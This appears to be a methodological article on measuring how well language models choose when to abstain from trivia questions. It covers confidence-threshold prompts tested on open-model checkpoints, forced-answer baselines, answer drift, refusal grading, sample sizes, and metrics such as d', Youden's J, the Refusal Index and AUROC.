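The main tests used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. For each model, Moon tested a version trained on example replies, a later one trained on preferences between replies, and the final release. The 12 checkpoints share much of their training data and methods, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence. Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

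The table gives the percentage of 500 trivia questions on which the models abstained. The rule, which Kalai and colleagues wrote, followed the question in the user's message.

| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, t = 0.5 | Line, t = 0.75 | Line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final release | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
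| Tulu 3 8B, final release | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

At t = 0.75, adding the line raised the checkpoints' mean abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered mean abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, although under the rule a stricter threshold should raise abstention. Even without a rule, adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

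With the line, the model already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, so the flat result could be partly a ceiling effect. But abstention did not rise under the rule without the line either, where it had plenty of room to. Four of the other models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

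Moon also kept the threshold at 75% and changed the words around it.

| Wording | Mean abstention |
|---|---|
| The original rule | 20% |
| The original rule, preceded by a request for a reply of a few words | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Points: +1 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
| Reply "I don't know" if the probability is below 75%, with the points for each outcome | 35% |
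| Say "I don't know" if you do not know, with no threshold | 55% |

All but the last wording imply the same threshold, yet abstention ranged from 9% to 35%. The instruction with no number produced the most abstention. The three wordings that spelled out "I don't know" as a reply produced more abstention than the three that did not, though they differ in other ways. The request for brevity lowered abstention, so the "I abstain" line probably did not raise abstention merely by shortening replies.

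### Giving the model the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it has no good estimate of its chance of being right. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. For 50 questions, the prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, stated a probability that the answer was correct (80%, for example), gave the rule, and asked the model to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers, so it didn't need to judge its own accuracy.

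At a stated probability of 80%, the model should give the answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. At 40% it should abstain in both cases, and at 95% it should answer in both. Moon measured how far the probability of giving the answer fell between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 in cases where the model should switch from answering to abstaining, then subtracted the fall in cases where it should not switch. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

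This measure gives a low score to a model that responds gradually instead of switching at the threshold. A fairly gradual response centered on the right thresholds would score only 0.22. Moon therefore also estimated the stated probability at which each checkpoint was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the final OLMo 3 release, this point was 55%, 64% and 68% at t = 50%, 75% and 90%, so it rose with t but only about a third as much. For the final Tulu 3 release, it was 11%, 7% and 5%, so a stricter rule made the model slightly more willing to answer.

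Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so their results may reflect discounting of that probability as well as a failure to compare it with t. OLMo 3's decisions depended mostly on the stated probability, so its results are clearer evidence of a failure to apply the threshold.

When the question and answer were removed and only the numbers were left, the average score rose from 0.037 to 0.182, and one Tulu 3 checkpoint reached 0.51. Like Wu and colleagues' result with a bare gamble, this suggests that some models can make the comparison in isolation but not during another task.

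Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with the question present, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 on 20 questions each. But when they had to judge their own answers instead of using a supplied probability, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 still changed their abstention by only a few points, as the earlier table shows.

### Is it the wording or the size of the model?

One explanation for these results is that models respond to being told they may abstain but are little affected by the number. Moon's line, the instructions in Kim and Jung's experiment and the flat abstention rates that Wang and colleagues found all support this explanation. Zong and colleagues similarly found that the points for abstaining mattered far more than the penalty for an error.

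That explanation cannot cover the four frontier models, because their prompts at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 differed only in the numbers, and their abstention mostly rose. Moon gave the same rule to the final releases of the four small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the same benchmark. Going from t = 0.75 to t = 0.9 changed their abstention by between −3.0 and +1.5 points, and none abstained detectably more. Kumaran and colleagues also found that large models declined more often as the instructed threshold rose, although GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. These results fit the idea that small models can't follow a numerical threshold and large ones partly can.

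Model size is not a sufficient explanation either. The two 32-billion-parameter models in Moon's tests responded to t no more than the small ones when answering questions, although in three model families the larger model responded more to a supplied probability. Several recent commercial models also ignored penalties in the test by Wang and colleagues.

The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. In the open models, mentioning a way to abstain had a far larger effect than the number. In the frontier models, the number had some effect of its own, but nobody in these studies measured how much of the abstention came from the mention alone. Researchers could measure this by giving a frontier model Moon's line with no rule, then with each of several thresholds. Until then, developers can expect a rule in the prompt to change how often the model declines, but they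 can't count on the number to control it.

### Checks before trusting a stated threshold

Moon proposes two checks that need no answer key. Both assume that a model's chance of being right on a question does not depend on the threshold in the prompt. If that chance is below 50%, it is also below 90%, so a model that declines at the lower threshold must decline at the higher one. It follows that:

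1. Coverage must not rise as t rises.
2. No question that the model declines at a low t should get an answer at a higher t.

The second check can catch failures that the first misses. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions at both t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, but at 0.9 it answers 12 questions that it declined at 0.5. The model passes the first check because coverage is the same, even though its decisions on those 12 questions contradict the rule.

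Moon's checkpoints failed both. Under the original rule, their average coverage rose with t. Across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, they reversed themselves in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions, ranging from 1.4% for one OLMo 2 checkpoint to 40.1% for the final OLMo 3 release.

Grading and sampling noise can both inflate or hide reversals. Many of the abstentions were vague replies that a grading model counted as abstentions. When Moon counted only replies whose first sentence declared an abstention, the three OLMo 3 checkpoints still had reversals on 32% to 54% of questions, but the other models had them on at most 2.3%. Some reversals may also be noise. In a separate test, Moon sampled five replies to the same prompt for each of 100 questions from the final OLMo 3 release, and the decision was the same in all five for only 45 questions. A developer whose product samples its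 replies should therefore run the prompt twice at the same threshold and count how many decisions change, because only reversals beyond that number are evidence against the rule.

A model can pass both checks without following the threshold. It passes if it declines everything, or if it ignores the number and makes the same decisions every time. With the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints had reversals on only 0.2% to 7.6% of questions, largely because they declined nearly all of them. A model can also score well without following the threshold. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 at t = 0.75 without that line, well above the score for declining everything, but it abstained at about the same rate at every threshold.

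Three further comparisons help to rule out these cases:

- On questions of mixed difficulty, coverage should clearly fall as t rises. If it stays flat, the number is probably doing nothing.
- A version of the prompt that offers the same way to abstain but has no number shows how much of the effect comes from the offer alone.
- Questions that the model answers at t = 0.5 but declines at t = 0.75 should be ones it would get right between 50% and 75% of the time if forced to answer. If it would get 90% of them right, the model is declining too readily.

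The last comparison needs an answer key, and enough questions must change from answered to declined to give a stable percentage.

A prompt that fails these checks may still be useful. A developer can keep "answer only if you are 75% sure" because it happens to give the right coverage, just as they might keep "answer only if you are confident". But they should choose it by its measured results, and should not tell users that the answers are at least 75% likely to be right.

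## Running the comparison on the same questions

A developer with two or more candidate prompts can compare them by running each one on the same questions, then finding out what the model would have answered where it declined. The test has seven steps:

1. Decide in advance what counts as a refusal, which measure of discrimination to use and how large a loss in it is acceptable.
2. Choose questions that have checkable answers and range from easy to hard for this model.
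3. Run every prompt on every question, with the settings the product will use.
4. Make the model answer the questions it declined, or all of them, under a prompt that forbids declining.
5. Grade the answers, class each reply as an answer or a refusal, and check a sample by hand.
6. Sort each prompt's results into the four outcomes (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), then calculate the difference in discrimination and its uncertainty.
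7. Compare the result with the acceptable loss.

### Choosing the questions

Each question should have one short answer that nobody would dispute. If the answer key leaves out an acceptable answer, the grader may mark a correct forced answer as wrong, and a false refusal will look justified. Open questions work better than multiple-choice ones because a forced guess between two options is right half the time, and each lucky guess makes a justified refusal look false.

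The test needs many questions the model would get wrong, to measure the hit rate, and many it would get right, to measure the false-alarm rate. Moon drew 500 questions from the quiz set TriviaQA and 500 from PopQA, with 50 from each tenth of PopQA's popularity range. This gave the small open models a workable mix of right and wrong forced answers. SimpleQA Verified was much less suitable for them. Even with no rule in the prompt, the four final releases got only 12 to 22 of the 200 questions Moon used right (6% to 11%). Under the 75% rule, the final OLMo 3 release answered 24 of the 200 and got all 24 wrong.

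The set should include many questions of medium difficulty. A mix of only trivial and impossible questions would produce enough right and wrong answers, but almost any model could tell the trivial questions from the impossible ones.

### Forcing an answer

Pan et al. and Zong et al. collect forced answers only to the questions a model declined. For testing a single prompt, this takes fewer extra replies than forcing an answer to every question. With 1,000 questions and a 30% refusal rate, it takes 300 instead of 1,000.

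The saving can disappear when there are several prompts. If five prompts have refusal rates of 20%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 80% on 1,000 questions, a second pass for each prompt takes 2,400 extra replies in total. Moon instead collected one forced answer to every question and used those answers as the baseline for all the prompts, which would take 1,000 extra replies here.

The developer should ask for the forced answer in a fresh conversation, because the model may decline more readily if the original prompt says that a guess will follow, as in the experiments by Zong and colleagues. Apart from requiring an answer, the forcing prompt should stay close to the prompts under test. Pan and colleagues kept the same sample questions and answer format, and changed only the instruction about refusing and the number of refusals among the examples.

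Asking the model why it declined cannot replace forcing it to answer. Ling and colleagues asked their models whether they had abstained because they could not solve a logic problem or because the problem had no answer. Every problem had an answer, but the models gave the second reason for 94.6% to 100% of these abstentions.

### When the answers change too

A new prompt can change what a model answers (*answer drift*) as well as whether it answers. Moon's scores imply a clear case in Phi-4 at a threshold of 75%. When told to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", Phi-4 answered 60% of the questions. Those answers were about 8 percentage points less accurate than its forced answers to the same questions, perhaps because the instruction discouraged it from working toward an answer.

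Drift can be mistaken for a change in refusal quality. In the earlier example, Prompt A declined 25 of 100 questions. Suppose a new Prompt D declines the same 25 but also asks for very short replies, and 10 of the answers that were right under A are now wrong.

| Prompt and method | Declined, wrong if forced | Declined, right if forced | Answered, wrong | Answered, right | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
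| A, either method | 20 | 5 | 30 | 45 | 1.03 |
| D, forcing only declined questions | 20 | 5 | 40 | 35 | 0.72 |
| D, one forced answer to every question | 20 | 5 | 30 | 45 | 1.03 |

The first method gives a large fall in discrimination, although the model made the same decision on every question. If the 10 answers had changed from wrong to right instead, d' would have risen to 1.38 under this method. With one fixed set of forced answers, d' stays the same and the 10 changed answers appear separately.

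In Moon's comparison, the treatment of drift decided whether the models' refusals looked slightly or much worse than an alternative. For each model, the alternative was to decline the same number of questions, but to pick those whose answers the model had rated least likely to be correct when asked in a fresh chat. On average, the models' own refusals withheld 6.8 more right answers per 100 refusals than the alternative. The difference fell to 1.3 when Moon kept only questions whose answer had not changed between two of the prompts, and rose to 14.8 when Moon scored each answered question by the answer actually given.

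Pan and colleagues checked for drift by comparing correctness under pairs of prompts and found agreement above 90%. But they could compare only questions that the model had answered under both prompts, which leaves out those where its decision to answer changed. High agreement is also weak evidence against drift when nearly every answer is wrong. Gemma-3-12B got about 6% of its attempted SimpleQA answers right, and two unrelated sets of answers with that accuracy would agree on correctness about 89% of the time.

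Comparing the text of the answers doesn't work well either. For models that write long replies, Moon found that replies under different prompts almost never matched exactly, so a grader has to judge whether two replies give the same answer. Some answers will change even between two runs of the same prompt, so, as with reversed decisions, only changes beyond that level are evidence of drift.

Scoring refusals against a fixed set of forced answers can count a sensible refusal as a mistake, because a prompt may make the model worse at a question it answered correctly under another prompt. It is therefore best to report both discrimination measured against the fixed answers and the accuracy of the answers users would receive.

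### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Moon counted abstentions in two ways. A script searched the first sentence of each reply for phrases such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "abstain". A grading model, Qwen3-30B, classified each reply by whether it attempted an answer. Under the plain 75% rule, both methods counted the same 12.7% of replies as abstentions, and the grader counted another 7.7% that the script had missed. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all abstentions were counted only by the grader. For RL-Zero General, a reasoning model in the OLMo 3 family, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the script counted 1%. Moon did not resolve this discrepancy.

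An undeclared abstention may be a vague reply that never gives the requested fact, a late admission of ignorance, or a reply that hit the length limit. In each case the user gets no answer, but the model may not have decided to decline. The better method depends on whether the developer cares more about what users receive or about whether the model decided to decline.

The method of counting abstentions can change the result considerably. In a separate analysis of the final OLMo 3 release, with a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, using the script's count of abstentions instead of the grader's lowered the average score from −0.27 to −0.54. The replies and the set of answers used to score them were the same in both cases.

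Using a script to count refusals can also bias a comparison between prompts. When the prompt told models to reply "I abstain", the two methods disagreed on only 0.4% of replies. A script would therefore catch nearly all the refusals under that prompt but miss many under the plain one, which would exaggerate the increase in refusals. This is another reason to specify the same refusal reply in every prompt. Where the prompts have to differ, a grader that reads the content is safer.

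The grader also needs checking. Moon had a second grading model, gpt-oss-20b, assess about 3,300 replies. The two graders agreed on whether the model had abstained in 97.5% of cases. Where both classed the reply as an attempted answer, they agreed on whether it was correct in 98.2% of cases. Moon also labeled 300 replies without knowing which model or prompt had produced them, and a separate Claude model labeled the same replies independently.

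| Sample | Main grader | Second grader | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 random replies | 97.1% | 95.4% | 83.8% |
| 60 replies on which the main grader and the script disagreed | 86.7% | 83.3% | 10.0% |

The figures measure agreement with the final labels. The script's figures also reflect its cruder test of correctness, which searched the reply for an accepted answer. The random sample included only replies given under the plain 75% rule, so it does not show how accurate the grader was under other wordings. A developer should draw the hand-checked sample from every prompt in the comparison and add cases where the graders disagree.

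### How many questions to ask, and how often

A hundred questions are enough to illustrate the four outcomes but too few to compare prompts. With 100 questions, Prompt A's d' of 1.03 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.8 to 1.2.

Measures of discrimination need somewhat more data than simpler scores. Pan and colleagues recalculated their Refusal Index, which estimates how closely refusals track errors, on random subsets of 50 to 2,000 questions. The index needed about 25% more questions than accuracy on answered questions did to become equally stable.

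*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for how many questions are needed to compare two models on the same questions, and the formula also works for comparing two prompts. The developer specifies the smallest difference worth detecting, the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference, and the number of replies per question. Halving the smallest difference worth detecting roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

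A single reply per question can mislead if the product samples its replies. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the published gap between two different models. Zong and colleagues asked each question once and avoided most of this variation by using settings with little or no randomness. Their intervals therefore account only for variation from the choice of questions.

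Results without randomness may not hold for a product that samples its replies. On 100 questions with a penalty of 3, the final SmolLM3 release scored −0.52 when it always chose the most likely next token and −0.94 when Moon sampled its replies. The developer should test with the product's own settings and, if these involve sampling, collect several replies to each question. Repeats reduce the noise from sampling but not from the choice of questions, so after a few repeats, adding questions is usually better.

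Five replies to one question are not five independent pieces of evidence, and an analysis that treats them as such will make its intervals too narrow. A *paired bootstrap* avoids this:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set. Some questions will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn question, take all of its results together, including every reply under both prompts and the forced answer.
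3. Calculate discrimination for each prompt on this sample, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times, and use the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Because each resample uses the same questions for both prompts, an unusually hard sample affects both, and much of that variation cancels out in the comparison. Moon used 2,000 such resamples and kept the mix of datasets and popularity levels constant in each.

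It also helps to run the ordinary prompt twice and analyze the two runs as if they came from different prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind on two samples from the same model. If the interval for the difference between the two runs clearly excludes zero, the analysis is probably underestimating the noise.

### Showing that refusal quality survived

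A developer who makes a model more cautious usually wants to show that it chooses its refusals as well as before. Finding no statistically significant difference does not show this, because a small enough test can't detect any difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about testing whether smaller versions of models match the originals.

The developer should set the largest tolerable loss before seeing any results, then check whether the interval excludes a larger one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing this margin on a practical requirement instead of a round number. For example, if a model catches 40% of its errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the developer might require it to still catch at least 33% at the same false-alarm rate, which allows d' to fall by about 0.2.

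The table shows four possible results. The intervals are illustrative, but their widths are realistic for test sets of these sizes.

| Questions | Change in d' | 95% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.05 | −0.40 to +0.30 | Undecided |
| 2,700 | −0.05 | −0.17 to +0.07 | Any loss is tolerable |
| 7,500 | −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.05 | There is a loss, but it is tolerable |
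| 2,700 | −0.35 | −0.47 to −0.23 | The loss is too large |

The first two results have the same estimate and neither is statistically significant, but only the larger test rules out a loss greater than 0.2. The third result is statistically significant and still passes. Passing depends only on the lower end of the interval, because an improvement in discrimination is welcome.

Moon used a margin of 2 percentage points to check whether fine-tuning had reduced a model's accuracy on forced answers. In one case accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, but the lower bound was a fall of 2.7 points, so the model failed the check.

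When there is no obvious margin, the developer can report the smallest one that the results would satisfy, so that readers can apply their own standard. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own workings, reports its margin this way. In the table, the smallest margin would be 0.40 for the first test and 0.17 for the second.

### Signs of a spoiled test

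Some results should lead the developer to fix the test before interpreting it:

- The refusal rate is close to 0% or 100%. A test can't measure how well a model chooses what to decline if it declines almost nothing or almost everything. For Llama-3-8B, which answered almost nothing once it had permission to decline, d' would depend on a handful of replies. The code that Pan and colleagues published returns a Refusal Index of 0 when the refusal rate is exactly 0% or 100%. This looks like a finding that refusals are unrelated to errors, but it only means that there was nothing to measure.
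- The model still declines when told to answer. Pan and colleagues count these replies as wrong, which makes the original refusals look justified although nobody knows what the model would have answered. It is better to leave them out and report how many there were, or to reword the forcing prompt if there are more than a few. When Moon collected forced answers to 3,000 quiz questions from the final OLMo 3 release, the model declined 28 and ran into the length limit on 432. Moon excluded both groups.
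- The format or length of the replies has changed. An intermediate training version of SmolLM3 ran into the length limit on 99% of its replies under the 75% rule, and the grader counted many of the unfinished replies as abstentions. The model scored +0.16, while the three later versions scored between −0.88 and −1.08. For the final OLMo 3 release, the limit cut off 11% of replies. Its score was −0.14 if all of these counted as abstentions and −0.48 if they all counted as wrong answers.

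## Choosing a measure that does not move with the refusal rate

Grading the replies gives a developer four counts for each prompt. The developer then needs to turn these counts into a number that measures how well the model chose its refusals. In the 100-question example, A and B differed only in propensity, and C discriminated much worse. A suitable measure should therefore score A and B about the same and C lower.

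| Prompt | Refusal rate | Accuracy on answered questions | F-score | Youden's J | d' | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.56 |
| B | 61% | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 1.04 | 0.57 |
| C | 61% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

C scores below B on all five measures. B scores well above A on accuracy and J, but well below A on the F-score. A and B score the same only on d' and the Refusal Index (RI).

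### Scores that move with the refusal rate

Any single score over all the questions has to give a refusal some value. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that overall accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate (the share of questions answered wrongly) counts it as a right answer. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy values a refusal halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. On any of these measures, a model's score can change simply because it declines more or less often. For example, declining questions at random lowers the hallucination rate.

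Accuracy on answered questions excludes refusals, so it doesn't reflect the coverage lost to them. It can rise just because the model becomes more cautious, as the move from A to B showed.

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answered questions and the share of all questions answered correctly. If that share is a and the refusal rate is r, the formula simplifies to 2a/(2 − r). For prompt A it gives 0.90/1.75, or 0.51. This score penalizes refusals heavily. A model that answered all 100 questions and got 50 right would score 0.50, well above prompt B. Answering one more question raises the expected F-score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score, so under prompt A any guess with better than a 26% chance would help.

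Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Zong and colleagues call it "abstention informedness". It is better than the other two measures because it is 0 for random refusals and 1 for perfect ones, whatever the refusal rate. Between those extremes, though, J still changes with the refusal rate. The next table shows this for an imaginary model whose d' stays at 1.03 while its cutoff shifts, again with half the forced answers wrong.

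| Refusal rate | Accuracy on answered questions | F-score | J | RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 44% | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 61% | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 82% | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.55 |

J is highest when the cutoff lies midway between the two groups of questions, and it falls as the cutoff moves in either direction. A prompt that makes a model that rarely refuses somewhat more cautious will therefore usually raise J, even if the model gets no better at telling the two groups apart. This probably explains why Zong and colleagues found a higher J when they gave GPT-5 mini their five principles, since d' stayed at about 1.2.

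### From four counts to the Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues define RI as Spearman's rank correlation between a model's probability of declining each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated.

A test with one reply per question shows only whether the model declined and whether its forced answer was wrong, not these probabilities. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between these two yes-or-no outcomes has a maximum that depends on the refusal rate. The manual entry for Stata's *tetrachoric* command illustrates this with a table in which one outcome occurs in a quarter of cases and the other in half, the same shares as for prompt A. Even with the strongest association these shares allow, the ordinary correlation is only 0.577,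 while the tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson devised for such tables, reaches 1.

RI uses the tetrachoric correlation. For prompt A, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Assume that each question has two hidden values, the model's reluctance to answer it and its difficulty for the model. Both follow a standard normal curve, and their correlation is ρ.
2. The model declines when reluctance exceeds a threshold. It declined 25% of the questions, so the threshold is the point with 25% of the normal curve above it, 0.67.
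3. A forced answer is wrong when difficulty exceeds a second threshold. Half of the forced answers were wrong, so this threshold is 0.
4. For any ρ, the normal model now gives the expected share of questions above both thresholds, the ones declined and wrong if forced. Out of 100 questions it is 12.5 when ρ is 0, 16.3 when ρ is 0.3 and 25 when ρ is 1. The other three cells follow by subtraction, because the refusal and error rates are fixed.
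5. Choose the ρ that makes the four observed counts most likely (maximum likelihood). Here that is the value whose expected count matches the 20 observed, ρ = 0.57.
6. Convert ρ to a rank correlation with the formula RI = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), which gives 0.56.

For B and C, the first threshold is −0.28 because the model declined 61% of the questions. The observed count of 40 for B gives a ρ of 0.58 and an RI of 0.57, and the observed count of 33 for C gives 0.16 for both measures.

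Stata also gives a shortcut that works on a pocket calculator. The shortcut multiplies the two counts in which the model chose well (declined and wrong, answered and right), divides by the product of the other two, and raises the result to the power π/4. This gives α, and ρ is about (α − 1)/(α + 1). The estimates for the three prompts are 0.61, 0.59 and 0.16, so the one for A is a little off. The same page has a formula for the standard error, which is about 0.14 for A. With only 100 questions, A's true ρ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8.

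The statistical model also predicts how many right answers should remain at each refusal rate. The curve starts at the language model's forced accuracy, when it declines nothing, and ends at zero, when it declines everything. Pan and colleagues prove that a higher ρ raises the whole curve between these ends. The curve through A starts at 50 right answers, passes through 45 at a refusal rate of 25%, and predicts 28.8 at 61%, compared with the 29 that B gave and the 22 that C gave.

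At the new refusal rate, C gives about seven fewer right answers than we would expect if its judgment were as good as A's. Many readers will find this difference easier to grasp than a correlation.

Holding the F-score fixed implies a straight line, which is much less plausible. On that line, at A's score of 0.51, a model that declined every question would still answer a quarter of them correctly.

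### What one table cannot show

The steadiness of RI and d' and the claim that A and B discriminate equally well both depend on assumptions about normal curves. One two-by-two table can't test these assumptions, because it contains three independent proportions and the model behind RI has three adjustable quantities, the two thresholds and ρ. The model therefore always fits perfectly, as Muthen and Hofacker (1988) explain in *Testing the Assumptions Underlying Tetrachoric Correlations*. The model behind d' and c also always fits perfectly, because it converts two rates into two other numbers.

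Muthen and Hofacker recall that in 1912 the statistician Udny Yule objected to Pearson's method, which assumes a hidden scale, by saying that "all those who have died of smallpox are equally dead". The objection applies less to refusals, because a model has a probability of declining each question, which repeated sampling can estimate. But this probability and the error rate may not be related in the way the normal model assumes.

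Pan and colleagues tried to check this by comparing four *copulas*, which are formulas for how two quantities vary together. They fitted each to SimpleQA results from 16 models under four prompts. The normal copula had the best average log-likelihood, at −1,832, compared with −1,859 for Student-t, −2,087 for Gumbel and −2,200 for Clayton.

This is weaker support than it seems, because Pan and colleagues fixed the refusal and error rates at their observed values, which leaves only one cell of each table free to vary. Any copula that can match the observed count in that cell fits perfectly, so all such copulas should tie. The differences must have come from something else, such as tables outside a copula's range or a numerical search that stopped too early. The Student-t result suggests that the search stopped too early, because that family includes the normal copula as a limiting case, so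 its best fit can't be worse than the normal copula's.

The prediction depends on the choice of copula. A Clayton copula fitted to prompt A predicts 31 right answers at B's refusal rate if the link between reluctance and difficulty is tightest among easy questions, and 27 if it is tightest among hard ones. The normal copula predicts 28.8. B's 29 might therefore reflect slightly better or slightly worse judgment than A's, depending on an assumption nobody has tested. C's 22 is below the prediction in all three cases.

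More data makes it possible to test for normality. Muthen and Hofacker use three yes-or-no variables at a time, which give seven independent proportions for six adjustable quantities, leaving one to test the fit. A developer could use whether the model declined under the first prompt, whether it declined under the second, and whether its forced answer was wrong. Graded data leaves more proportions for the test: *smartcor* (2026), which describes software for choosing correlation methods, tests normality on a five-by-five table, which leaves 15. A developer could build a similar table by sampling each question several times and grouping the questions by how often the model declined and how often it erred.

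The doubtful assumption behind d' is equal spread. Comparing several prompts can help test it, if each prompt shifts only propensity. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) should then give a straight line, with a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal. A and B give a slope of 1.01, but any two points lie on a line, so checking for a straight line takes at least three prompts. If refusals had the unequal spreads that Cacioli found in answer probabilities, a shift in propensity alone, as large as the one from A to B, could lower d' by almost 0.2 or raise it by 0.3.

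RI can also change with the difficulty of the question set when d' does not. Suppose the model would get 90 of 100 questions wrong, and it declines 36 of those and one of the ten it would get right. The hit and false-alarm rates are still 40% and 10%, so J and d' are the same as for prompt A, but RI drops from 0.56 to 0.45. Neither measure is wrong, because they define unchanged judgment differently. This is one more reason to compare prompts on identical questions.

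The estimate of RI can also differ from RI as defined, because the calculation treats a refusal as settled once reluctance crosses the threshold, while a model that samples its replies may decline a question on one run and answer it on the next. Suppose each question's probability of refusal equals its probability of error, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. RI is then 1 by definition. But if refusal and error are each drawn once per question, independently, a third of the questions fall in each of the two "good" cells and a sixth in each of the others, which gives an estimate of 0.48. RI estimated from single replies therefore tends to understate the correlation it is meant to measure. It is still useful for comparing two prompts, although a prompt that only made decisions more consistent from run to run could raise the estimate.

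### Measures that need a graded signal

If a developer has a score for how doubtful the model is about each question, they can try every possible cutoff, not just the one the prompt produced. The usual summary is *AUROC*, the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen question the model would get wrong has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen one it would get right, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. Calculating AUROC doesn't require assuming that the scores follow normal curves, and the result doesn't depend on the cutoff.

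These advantages disappear when the only score is whether the model declined. AUROC is then (1 + J)/2, which gives 0.65 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.55 for C, so it moves with the refusal rate as J does. If the normal model with equal spread holds, the rest of the curve can be calculated from d', and the area under it is about 0.77 for both A and B and 0.57 for C. Gupta and Tanwisuth draw curves of this kind for safety refusals, treating each system prompt as one point and averaging d' across the prompts for each model. This average is a reasonable summary of a model but a poor way to compare prompts. The average d' for A, B and C would be 0.78, which is not close to the value for any of them.

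The doubt score can come from the probability the model assigned to its answer, from a confidence level it states, or from how often it declines when asked the same question many times. Only the last measures the refusals themselves. A prompt could make a model decline the wrong questions while leaving its answer probabilities as informative as before, and an AUROC based on those probabilities would not show the problem.

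Repeated sampling takes many replies. Pan and colleagues used 100 per question to check RI, which itself needs at most two. Across their models, RI had a correlation of 0.85 with the AUROC from repeated sampling, higher than any of the simpler scores they tried. This is good evidence that RI ranks models sensibly, but weaker evidence on whether small differences between two prompts are real.

A *risk–coverage curve* shows the same kind of data in a form closer to a developer's decision. The model answers the least doubtful 10% of the questions, then the least doubtful 20%, and so on, and the curve plots the error rate among the answers at each step. A developer can then see what share of questions the model can answer without exceeding a given error rate. The area under this curve, AURC, is lower for better systems, but it depends on how much the model knows as well as on how well its doubt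 scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time but has useless doubt scores gets an AURC of 0.10, which is better than the 0.15 of a model that is right half the time and ranks its answers perfectly. AURC should therefore be used to compare two prompts only if the forced answers are the same under both.

Researchers can plot the model's behavior against an outside score of how strongly each question calls for a refusal. Dong and colleagues do this for decisions to act, using the slope of the response curve as the counterpart of d' and its crossover point as the counterpart of c. For factual questions, the score could be the share of wrong answers when the model is made to answer each question several times. A steep slope would then mean that the model sharply separates questions it usually gets wrong from ones it usually gets right.

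Psychologists often prefer *meta-d'* for confidence ratings because people find it easier to spot their errors on an easy task than on a hard one. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) recommend using it with language models for the same reason. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need on the main task to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d' gives the *M-ratio*. An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information available. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 each made at least 10,000 judgments on each of three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. Every M-ratio was below 1.

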